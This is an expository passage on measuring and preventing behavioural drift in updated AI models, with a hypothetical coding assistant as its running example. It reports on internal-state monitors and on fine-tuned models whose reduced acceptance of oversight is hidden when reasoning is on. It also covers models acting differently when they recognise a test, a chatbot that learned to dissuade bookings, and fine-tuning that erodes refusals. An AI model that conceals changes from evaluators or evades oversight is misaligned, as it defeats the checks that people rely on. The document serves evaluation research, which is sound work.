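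With these settings, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 940 checkpoints, or about one every six months if checkpoints are five hours apart. A lasting fall of one standard error would set off the alarm after about ten checkpoints on average, or a little over two days. A test that judged each checkpoint alone, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 52 checkpoints, or 11 days, to detect the same fall.

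A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer wait to detect a real change. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, gives a guarantee for a version of CUSUM that adds up log-likelihood ratios. With the alarm level set to the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, this version runs for at least 1,000 results on average before a false alarm.

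CUSUM depends heavily on an accurate reference score. If the March version happened to score one standard error too high, every later checkpoint will seem to fall short by that amount, and the alarm will probably sound after about ten checkpoints even if nothing has changed. The company should either measure the reference version much more thoroughly than any one checkpoint or rerun it alongside each checkpoint.

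Detection settings that work for one model can also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for drift within long conversations, using a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini. With the settings unchanged, the rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

*Who Drifted* compares three ways of monitoring a judge model. Repeatedly testing the latest scores against a fixed threshold raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, had false-alarm rates of 8% and 3%, but it detected a slight increase in leniency only 8% and 40% of the time. The paper's own method, which resembles the betting test in Behavioral Shift Auditing, had a false-alarm rate of about 3% and detected each type of drift at least 83% of the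 time.

### Small losses that each pass

The opposite danger is a loss too gradual to set off an alarm. In the earlier example, Pilcrow's habit of writing safe queries weakens by half a percent at every two-hourly checkpoint. Starting from 96%, the first loss is about 0.5 points. A test with a standard error of 1.1 points would flag a loss of that size about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% for an unchanged model. If the company compares each checkpoint only with the one before, the chance of a flag stays about that low in every comparison. If it compares each one with the March release, the gap passes the minimum detectable drift of 3.1 points after seven checkpoints, or 14 hours.

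Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. A new drug can sometimes be approved if a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares a new drug only with the most recently approved one, the drugs can get steadily worse while every trial succeeds. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies whether the same could happen to diagnostic software, which a company can update far more easily than a drug.

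The simulated program decided whether patients had a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Each proposed update lowered one of these measures by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two switched roles with each update. An update passed only if testing showed that neither measure was more than five points worse than in the comparison version and that at least one was better. The table gives the average results after 200 rounds.

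| Approval rule | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Under the second rule, the program lost about seven points on both measures through roughly nine approved updates, even though each update had to meet a stricter standard than an ordinary drift test sets. The developer had to show that the update was not much worse, which is harder with a small sample. A test that only looks for significant drift is easier to pass with a small sample, so Pilcrow's maker would be at even greater risk of bio-creep if it released every checkpoint that showed no significant fall.

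Comparing updates only with the first version also has a weakness, because an update could undo most of the earlier progress and still look acceptable beside the original. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved the program for a while, then alternated between making it worse and making it better. The program started at about 70% on both measures. It ended at 75% under the first-version rule and at about 80% under the rules that also used later versions. Pilcrow's maker could guard against this by keeping the March release and the best version since then, and comparing each new checkpoint with both.

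The last rule in the table also has to account for repeated testing, since every comparison is another chance to approve a bad update. Feng and colleagues gave the rule an error budget of 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test falls outside the window. Without a window, the budget would eventually run so low that hardly any update could pass, however good it was. The rule also delays good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75% under the rule and 79% under a policy of approving everything.

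The error budget held when patients changed, as long as the same versions stayed better than the others. It failed when the ranking of versions kept changing, because old results were a poor guide to which version would do better next. This could easily happen to Pilcrow when a popular library changes and the version that worked best with the old library becomes the worst. Feng and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle routine updates and having experts do a full review every couple of years. A product that gets a new checkpoint every two hours would have more than 8,000 updates between those reviews, so it would need them much more often.

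## Checking answers against the model's internal state

A model that has changed can still pass a behavioural test if the change doesn't show in the settings the tester chose. Someone with access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Each layer of a small language model produces about 4,000 of these numbers for every token. Some patterns in the activations correlate with traits such as sycophancy, so a developer can measure whether an update has moved the model towards one of these traits.

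### Finding a direction for sycophancy

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that goes with a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, find one with a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues developed in 2025. For sycophancy, they instruct the model to agree with the user regardless of the facts, and then instruct it to do the opposite. The model answers 20 questions under five wordings of the instruction. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction, and the researchers average the activations at one layer over the rest:

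persona vector = average activations when sycophantic − average activations when not

Suppose a layer had only two numbers. If sycophantic answers average (4, 1) and the others average (1, −3), the vector is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the March version averages (2, 1) on some neutral prompts, its reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the June version averages (3, 2) on the same prompts, its reading is 3.4, so it has moved 1.4 in the sycophantic direction.

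The best evidence that these directions matter comes from steering, which adds the vector to the model's activations while it writes. Adding a sycophancy vector, for example, makes answers more sycophantic. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors taken from a model less than 1% of the way through pre-training could still steer the finished model, so a direction can survive a lot of later training. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors also predicted the personality changes caused by fine-tuning on narrow tasks.

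In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) checked readings for six traits, including sycophancy, in Llama 3.1 8B. They instructed the model to show each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the requested level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in every reading. The readings therefore respond to instructions, but this is weaker evidence that they respond correctly to training.

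Some traits yield no useful direction. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried 53 traits on two open models. The method failed for one trait in the first model and six in the second. The second model refused to write any "evil" examples, so there was nothing to average for that trait.

All these methods require access to the model's activations. The developer has that access, as does anyone studying an open model, but a programmer who uses Pilcrow through an editor doesn't.

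### Monitoring seven traits during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. They find a direction for each trait in the original model's activations. At each checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations just before the model starts to answer, and measure how far the average has moved along each direction.

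The monitor is meant to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a statistical model predicts the share of misaligned answers from the seven readings. It was fitted on four training sets and tested on three others. Of 468 new checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of those and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones. A version that instead used seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints.

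The monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs where answers became dangerous, it raised the alarm before that point in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. However, it uses fewer resources than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

The monitor also needs recalibrating when conditions change. Monitors fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and refitting on that model's own data cut the miss rate to 16%. Rewording the prompts used to find the directions raised the miss rate for the original models from 1.8% to 8.8%. When a model was misaligned from the start, the monitor failed, and recalibration didn't make it reliable. Nghiem and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on example answers, so their results don't show whether the monitor would work for a model trained on user approval.

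*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did include reinforcement learning, but with automatically checked maths and coding tasks. The researchers measured how far apart a model's activations were for examples with and without a trait. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven traits, with strengths from 0.57 to 0.95. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so a developer would need behavioural tests to learn which way behaviour changes as the distance grows. Reinforcement learning changed both the activations and the behaviour much less than fine-tuning on examples did.

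### Training with known shares of harmful advice

In October 2026, Kaplan compared internal readings with a calibrated behavioural test. The study used two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no such reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on answers to 6,000 medical questions, replacing a known share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Every copy received the same questions and the same amount of training. The copy trained only on correct answers served as the reference.

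Kaplan then gave the copies three sets of questions. The self-interest and oversight sets each have 30 questions in six wordings. The first asks whether the model would turn down resources or influence that its task doesn't require, and the second asks whether it would accept being stopped or modified. The third set has 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model labelled the replies, and hedged answers on the first two sets counted as failures.

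For the null test, Kaplan ran the questions twice on each of 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, two samples from the same combination typically differed by about three points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The judge model contributed only 2–16% of the variability in the main self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models' answers. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge. Readings of the unmodified Qwen also varied by up to three points between rented servers, enough to affect the smallest differences.

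The table gives the range of the minimum detectable drift, in percentage points, for comparisons that found little or no drift.

| Model and setting | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

Qwen with reasoning on gives the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its scores vary little and small drops are easier to detect. The harmful-request set is much less precise because it has only 35 questions and no rewordings.

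The next table shows the main results for Qwen. Drift is the difference from the reference version in percentage points, and the harmful medical answers are replies to questions that Kaplan kept out of training. The last row shows the change in the power-seeking reading as a share of the change in the fully harmful copy.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
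| Self-interest drift, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

At 75% harmful data, Qwen showed no detectable drift in self-interest with reasoning on (equivalence bound 2.9 points), and neither did a second copy trained with a different seed. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the desired answer 30.4 points less often than the reference version, which was 71% of the full reasoning-off drift of 42.9 points. The internal reading had also made 71% of its full movement by then. A company that tested this model only with reasoning on would have missed nearly all of the change.

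The 30-point figure may be a little high. Kaplan measured the same copy without reasoning in two later experiments and found drifts of 20.9 and 22.9 points. All three results are far larger than the minimum detectable drift.

On the oversight questions, the copy trained on 75% harmful data drifted by 10 points with reasoning off and showed no detectable drift with reasoning on. Llama, which can't reason before answering, drifted by 19 points on self-interest at 75% harmful data and by 31 points at 100%. Training on risky financial advice moved Llama's self-interest score by 41 points, so the effect isn't specific to medicine. The same training moved Qwen's score by 6 points with reasoning enabled, but that result was too uncertain to rely on.

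Training on correct advice also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. With reasoning off, that copy of Qwen had a refusal rate 31 points lower than the original model's. For the equivalent copy of Llama, it was 19 points lower. If Kaplan had used only the original models as the reference, a tester could have blamed this drop on training with harmful advice.

Kaplan also put 100 harmful exchanges in the original Qwen's prompt instead of training it on them. With reasoning on, the model's self-interest did not measurably change, but it left 55 of 790 questions unanswered because it ran out of space while reasoning. With correct exchanges in the prompt, it answered all 790.

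### How much reasoning hides the change

Kaplan stopped Qwen's reasoning after a set number of tokens and made it answer, to find out how much reasoning it takes to hide the drift. The table shows self-interest drift relative to the reference version under the same token limit.

| Reasoning limit | 75% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| 256 tokens | −4.7 | −20.4 |
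| 1,024 tokens | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| 4,096 tokens | −4.4 | −16.9 |

A few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift at 75%, even though most runs hit the token limit before the model had finished. The drift at 4,096 tokens was small but statistically detectable. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that used up all their tokens and asked again. This may have hidden some drift, because the interrupted replies looked somewhat worse than the others.

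Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or one sentence about thinking carefully, over and over. At 75% harmful data, drift was 22.9 points with nothing before the answer, about 15 with either filler and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter. Whether filler helps at all is less certain, because its difference from no reasoning was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons. (Kaplan abandoned an earlier filler about planning a trip to Kyoto because most of the answers turned out to be about the trip.)

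One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's earlier safety training more influence over the answer. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help distinguish these explanations. Reasoning also raised the reference version's score from 84% to 97%, leaving less room for differences at the top of the scale. That accounts for part of the effect, but it can't account for a gap of 20 or 30 points.

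There was little sign that Qwen reasoned its way to a self-interested position and then concealed it. Misaligned reasoning came before an acceptable answer in fewer than 2% of replies, but this is only rough evidence because Kaplan had checked the labelling method on answers and not on reasoning.

### Does a moved reading mean the model has drifted?

Suppose an update moves Pilcrow's sycophancy reading. Its maker can conclude that Pilcrow has become more sycophantic only if all of the following are true:

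1. The movement is larger than the random variation between training runs.
2. The direction represents sycophancy in the reference version.
3. Other effects of fine-tuning have not moved the reading.
4. The internal change affects the answers that users receive.

As with test scores, random variation between runs can be large. The power-seeking readings of two fully harmful copies of Qwen, trained with different seeds, differed by 16% of the full movement. Using a different sample of test prompts changed Kaplan's readings by only 1–3%. The 20% movement at the lowest dose in the table is barely larger than the difference between seeds, while the 71% movement at 75% harmful data is much larger.

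Steering supports the claim that a direction is connected with its trait, but doesn't show that the direction represents only that trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, for a simplified linear model of small interventions, that infinitely many different directions can have the same effect on the output. Part of a measured direction may therefore have no effect on answers, and a shift in the model's internal state along that part would change the reading without changing the behaviour.

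A direction can also mix traits. Nghiem and colleagues told the model to be fully corrigible in one of the prompts they used as the opposite of power-seeking, so a change in corrigibility could shift the power-seeking reading. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy has separable components with different directions, so a single sycophancy reading could stay the same while one component rose and another fell.

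The assumption that fine-tuning doesn't move the reading in other ways is the weakest of the four. Training a copy of Qwen on correct advice moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as the additional shift from harmful content, yet that copy didn't become less aligned on self-interest. Pilcrow's maker would need to train a matched copy on the same amount of ordinary data and compare the two.

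Nghiem and colleagues ran this kind of control with dangerous and sensible advice about extreme sports. In Llama, the sensible advice moved the seven readings 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment because the pattern across the readings differed. Using all seven readings is therefore safer than relying on the one named after the trait of interest.

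A real internal change may not reach users, as Qwen's results show when reasoning is on. The size of the internal change also need not match the size of the change in behaviour. Kaplan describes Llama's readings and behaviour as moving together, but at 75% harmful data its power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full change, while its self-interest drift had reached only 61% and its rate of harmful medical advice about half. In some of the models that Elcock and colleagues trained, sycophancy partly returned to its original level while the activations kept moving away from their original values.

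A change in a reading of the model's internal state is a good reason to test behaviour under more settings, but it isn't enough to establish drift. In Kaplan's study, the model's answers with reasoning turned off establish drift. Any statement of the result should include the reasoning setting, because a company that shortens or disables reasoning to save money could expose a change that its tests had missed.

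The model may also have changed even if the reading hasn't. None of the seven traits covers writing safe database queries, and neutral prompts, like ordinary test questions, can miss behaviour that only a particular cue triggers.

### How far Kaplan's results reach

Kaplan deliberately induced the drift in two models with 8 to 9 billion weights, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause hidden drift or whether reasoning hides it as well in larger models. It also used fixed example answers rather than a feedback loop. Most doses had only one training run. Runs at 90%, 95% and 99% all support the finding that drift appears late with reasoning on, but the exact point is uncertain.

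The study has one author, Kaplan, who used AI models to help with the code, analysis and drafting. Kaplan labelled only 20 replies to the self-interest, oversight and harmful-request questions, and an AI assistant labelled 60. The automatic labels agreed with these labels 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position, but in many replies the model misunderstood the question or took no position. Leaving those replies out reduced the drift at 75% with reasoning off from 30.4 to 27.5 points, so they don't explain the main result.

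A second judge model graded answers from 1 to 7. Its scores also showed essentially no change at 75% with reasoning on and fell by 1.74 points with it off, so the gap doesn't depend on one judge's labels. Kaplan released the code and scores, so others can repeat the analysis. Asking the models whether they had changed would not have been a useful check, because the altered weights would also produce the reply.

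### When a model recognises the test

Any set of questions can be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Two judge models gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for looking like a test. However, answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than answers to the other self-interest questions. Qwen mentioned being tested most often when the prompt contained 100 harmful exchanges. It did so in its reasoning on 75% of questions, yet its answers didn't drift in that condition. These results make recognition an unlikely explanation for Kaplan's findings, but they don't cover a model that hides a change on purpose.

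At least one outside evaluator has declined to give a safety verdict on a leading model because the model said too often that it was being tested (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). Such remarks are an imperfect guide to whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, since a model can recognise a test without saying so or without acting differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

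Comparing two versions of a model cancels much of the distortion that testing introduces, but only if both versions respond to being tested in the same way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often Anthropic's models took a forbidden shortcut in one task, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 57% to 34% without the line and from 53% to 7% with it. Adding the line therefore doubled the apparent improvement, from 23 points to 46. peralice describes the results, which come from a single task, as very tentative.

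Anthropic has looked for the same problem inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema quotes Anthropic's finding that readings of the model's internal state linked recognising a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

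Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. A model may therefore fail partly because it has misunderstood what the tester wants, and an update that corrects the misunderstanding could raise its score without changing how it treats users.

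Measuring how well models recognise tests is also difficult. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that the ranking of models on this ability could change depending on which model had written the sample of ordinary conversations. A question that detected recognition well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

A model is less likely to recognize a test made from real requests, which also keep the test up to date. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. For Pilcrow, recent customer files would work the same way if nothing marked them as a test. An assistant that also runs programs or sends messages is harder to test this way, because the test has to simulate the results of each action, and unrealistic results could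 reveal that it is a test.

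## What counts as successful prevention

Suppose Pilcrow's maker adds a safeguard to its training in March, tests the model again in June and finds that the share of safe database queries has hardly moved. It announces that the safeguard prevents drift. The reasoning is "we applied the measure, we saw no drift, so the measure prevents drift", and someone who carried an umbrella on a dry day could argue in the same way that umbrellas stop rain. The conclusion follows only if all of these are also true:

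1. Without the safeguard, the model would have drifted.
2. The test could have detected a drift large enough to matter.
3. The model still learned what the company wanted the updates to teach it.
4. No other behaviour got worse.
5. The result lasts over as many updates as the company plans to make.

### Turning the premises into criteria

To find out whether Pilcrow would have drifted without the safeguard, the company needs to compare it with an unprotected copy that receives the same updates. If safe queries fall by five points in that copy and by one point in the protected one, the safeguard prevented four points of drift. If neither copy moves, the test doesn't show whether the safeguard works. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes a standard comparison of this kind in continual learning research. Researchers train one model on a series of tasks with no protection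 to see how bad forgetting gets, and another on all the data at once as the target.

Comparing an updated system with its earlier versions is no substitute for comparing it with one updated without the safeguard. When Wolf and colleagues repeated training over four rounds, over-optimisation shrank as they retrained the reward model on fresh preferences. A company that added a safeguard in the third round and compared the result with the first would have credited the safeguard with an improvement that occurred without it.

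In a live feedback loop, the protected and unprotected copies can't get "the same updates" by training on the same data, because programmers react to whatever the model shows them. If the company trained both copies on reactions to the protected one, the unprotected copy would never earn rewards for its own bad habits. Each copy therefore needs its own randomly chosen users and its own loop. The company would knowingly be giving some programmers a version it expects to get worse, so it may have to use paid testers or stop the unprotected arm early.

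The company should also test the difference between the copies directly, because a statistically significant fall in only the unprotected copy is not enough evidence that the safeguard worked. Suppose safe queries fall by 3 points in the unprotected copy and by 1.5 in the protected one, each with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Only the larger fall is significant, but if the two errors are independent, the gap of 1.5 points has a margin of error of about 3.1, so chance could easily explain it.

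Before anyone sees the results, the company should set a tolerance for each behaviour, the largest change it will accept. It might allow one point for safe queries and ten for the share of suggestions that include a comment. It can claim to have kept a behaviour steady only if the equivalence bound, the largest change that the test can't rule out, is within that tolerance. Also before seeing the results, it should set a minimum for learning, such as 80% of the comparison copy's improvement on new code libraries.

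Tests have to cover more than the behaviour the safeguard protects, because blocking one kind of drift can lead to another. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which a chatbot lied about bookings, it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

A safeguard can also work well at each update and still fail in the long run. In the earlier example, Pilcrow's habit of writing safe queries weakened by half a percent at each two-hourly checkpoint. If a safeguard cut that loss by 90%, to 0.05%, Pilcrow would lose about 4% of the habit in a week and 89% in a year. (This is how bio-creep can defeat a safeguard that passes every test against the previous version.)

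### A model that never changes

A frozen model passes any test that measures only drift, because its behaviour stays the same, but it also never learns anything. Since any developer can reach zero drift by stopping training, a safeguard that reduces drift has to do better than simply training the model less. For the same reduction in drift, it has to let the model learn more.

Researchers call resistance to forgetting stability and the ability to learn new things plasticity. The two often conflict, because strong stability can make a model rigid, as *FIRE* (2026) notes. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) complains that researchers often treat plasticity as an afterthought. *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025) uses a score that takes both into account:

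trade-off = 2 × S × P ÷ (S + P)

Stability (S) and plasticity (P), each measured from 0 to 1, can be combined into a single score. A frozen model (S = 1, P = 0) scores 0, while a model with S = 0.95 and P = 0.8 scores 0.87. The score helps expose frozen models, but extra learning can offset lost safety, so a report on drift should give S and P separately.

*Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) shows how much learning can be lost in keeping measured forgetting low. Its models learned to classify images in a series of tasks.

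| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Replaying old examples | 95.5% | 17.1% |
| CoP2L, the paper's own method | 85.6% | 5.6% |
| iCaRL, an existing method | 75.8% | 1.5% |

Each method in the table forgets less than the one above it but also learns less. Someone who saw only the last column would pick iCaRL, even though it lost more than 20 points of accuracy on new tasks.

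Some methods for language models keep the original weights fixed and add a small set of new ones for each task. According to Chen and colleagues, this can bring forgetting close to zero, but what the model learns on one task then helps less with the others.

### Prevention, rollback and repair

Preventing drift is different from detecting it and rolling back the update. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 by restoring the earlier version, but people had already been using the sycophantic one for days. If Pilcrow writes 100,000 database queries a day and the share that are safe falls by five percentage points for two days, a rollback leaves 10,000 extra unsafe queries in customers' programs. A rollback also discards the update's improvements, and it works only if somebody has noticed the drift. Reactions to the faulty version may stay in the feedback log, where the next round of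 training could use them.

Testing every checkpoint before release is somewhere between the two. If the company discards each checkpoint that fails, users never encounter the drift that the test can detect. Training still pushes the model in the same direction, though, and if every checkpoint fails, users are left with a frozen model. A company that does this should report how many checkpoints it rejected.

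Repairing drift can also look like preventing it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused nearly all harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to as much as 85.7%. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase also cut the success rate by 50% without changing the weights, so the model seems to have kept its ability to recognise harmful requests. A developer that ended each round with such a repair could report almost no drift, although any checkpoint released before the repair would have been unsafe. Developers should therefore report results for the worst checkpoint that users received as well as the last one.

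### Holding a model near its starting point

The study by Elcock and colleagues comes closest to the design set out above. They trained four small open models on maths and programming, using two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to copy worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the models wrote their own solutions and a program checked the answers or ran the code. The researchers then compared each model with its original version on 15 aspects of alignment, such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and accepting shutdown.

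The study counted a result as equivalent if the drift was reliably within five percentage points in either direction, and classed the rest as shifted or indeterminate. It also repeated the fine-tuning on two of the models with the usual distance penalty, KL regularisation, at three strengths (β). This part used a finer breakdown of the scores.

| Training | Equivalent | Shifted | Indeterminate | Average drift, up or down |
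|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, four models | 32 of 60 | 18 | 10 | 5.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning, four models | 47 of 60 | 3 | 10 | 1.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, two models, no penalty | 33 of 112 | 32 | 47 | 4.7 points |
| Same, β = 0.05 | 30 of 112 | 33 | 49 | 4.3 points |
| Same, β = 0.1 | 35 of 112 | 27 | 50 | 3.8 points |
| Same, β = 0.5 | 46 of 112 | 13 | 53 | 2.3 points |

Drift clearly occurred without the penalty, and the strongest penalty cut it by about half. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced drift, but not that it kept the models within tolerance, because at β = 0.5 only 41% of the results were reliably within five points and nearly half were too uncertain to classify.

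The penalty pulls a model back towards its old behaviour whether the change was good or bad. Fine-tuning had improved 28 of the 60 scores and worsened 30, and a stronger penalty undid some of the improvements too. More seriously, the paper gives no table of maths and programming scores, so a reader can't tell how much the penalty reduced learning. Part of the fall from 4.7 to 2.3 points could have happened because the model learned less.

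The difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is large, but the runs differed in more than the training method. The reinforcement learning runs used a quarter to a half of the fine-tuning learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. They also took fewer than half as many steps and included a small distance penalty of their own. Each combination of model, method and task had only one training run.

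Other work makes it more likely that the method itself matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods at similar performance on the new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Their explanation is that a model learning from its own answers tends to settle on a solution close to its starting point, whereas fine-tuning can pull it arbitrarily far away.

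Measuring a model's distance from the starting model can't replace testing the behaviours that matter, because the average distance can be small even when the model has changed completely on a few prompts. Distance also predicts forgetting much better in some experiments than in others. In the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its own models and tasks, which means that distance accounted for about 27% of the variation.

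None of this shows that reinforcement learning on human approval causes as little drift, since human raters can be swayed by flattery in a way that a program checking maths answers can't. Elcock and colleagues point out that a reward with exploitable flaws can still produce sycophancy and deception.

### Leaving out the examples that do the damage

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, try to prevent drift by choosing which examples the model trains on. They calculate each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the weights. They suspected that examples with large gradients undo earlier safety training, because the model's own answers to them differ most from the ones it has to learn. From each batch, their method drops examples with unusually high or low error and keeps the 20% of the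 batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

They trained three models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each task they sent 520 harmful requests and counted how many succeeded. The table gives the average over the four stages and three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary training | Random fifth of the data | Distance penalty | Selected fifth |
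|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 43.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 6.0% |

Training on a random fifth of the data is an especially useful comparison because it separates the effect of using less data from the effect of choosing particular examples. A model that trains on less data is closer to the frozen model and has less opportunity to drift. Using less data accounted for about 20% of the improvement on Qwen2.5 and nearly half on the other two models. Choosing particular examples accounted for the rest.

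The method reduced drift but didn't prevent it. Before any training, 2.1% of the harmful requests succeeded with Qwen2.5 and 3.2% with Llama. Bach and colleagues include a tolerance in their mathematical statement of the problem but never set its value in the experiments, so there is no threshold for judging whether the method succeeded.

They report that the selected data kept performance on the new tasks competitive. But their average combines learning of new tasks with memory of older ones, and the detailed scores are more mixed. The next table shows how much each model's score on a task rose while the model trained on that task.

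| Model | Medical, ordinary training | Medical, selected data | Reading, ordinary training | Reading, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.0 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.1 | −0.8 | +14.2 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | +3.9 | +0.4 | +2.8 | +8.8 |

Two of the models learned essentially no medicine from the selected data. Training on a random fifth of the data raised the medical scores by 1.3 to 3.1 points, so the smaller amount of data isn't the reason. On reading comprehension, selection did as well as ordinary training or much better, and it also protected older skills. Qwen3's maths score ended at 61.8% with selection and 40.4% with ordinary training, although ordinary training had initially taught it more maths.

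The method drops examples with large gradients, and these may matter a great deal to a product like Pilcrow. In a sample of the general instructions, the examples with the largest gradients were mostly short replies, such as a category name. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with about 55 for examples with mid-range gradients. Most of Pilcrow's suggestions are short too, so the filter might remove much of what Pilcrow needs to learn from.

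Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer. On Llama, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 18.3% to 13.3%, but average task performance fell by 1.9 points. The other two models showed the same trade-off. A developer can choose a balance between safety and performance, but should report what it gave up.

Among other behaviours, truthfulness scores rose on all three models, and most commonsense reasoning scores stayed within two points of those from ordinary training. Four tasks are too few to show that the protection lasts, and an average over the stages can't show whether drift was still growing at the end. Task order also seems to matter, since only about 1% of harmful requests succeeded with Llama in two other orders.

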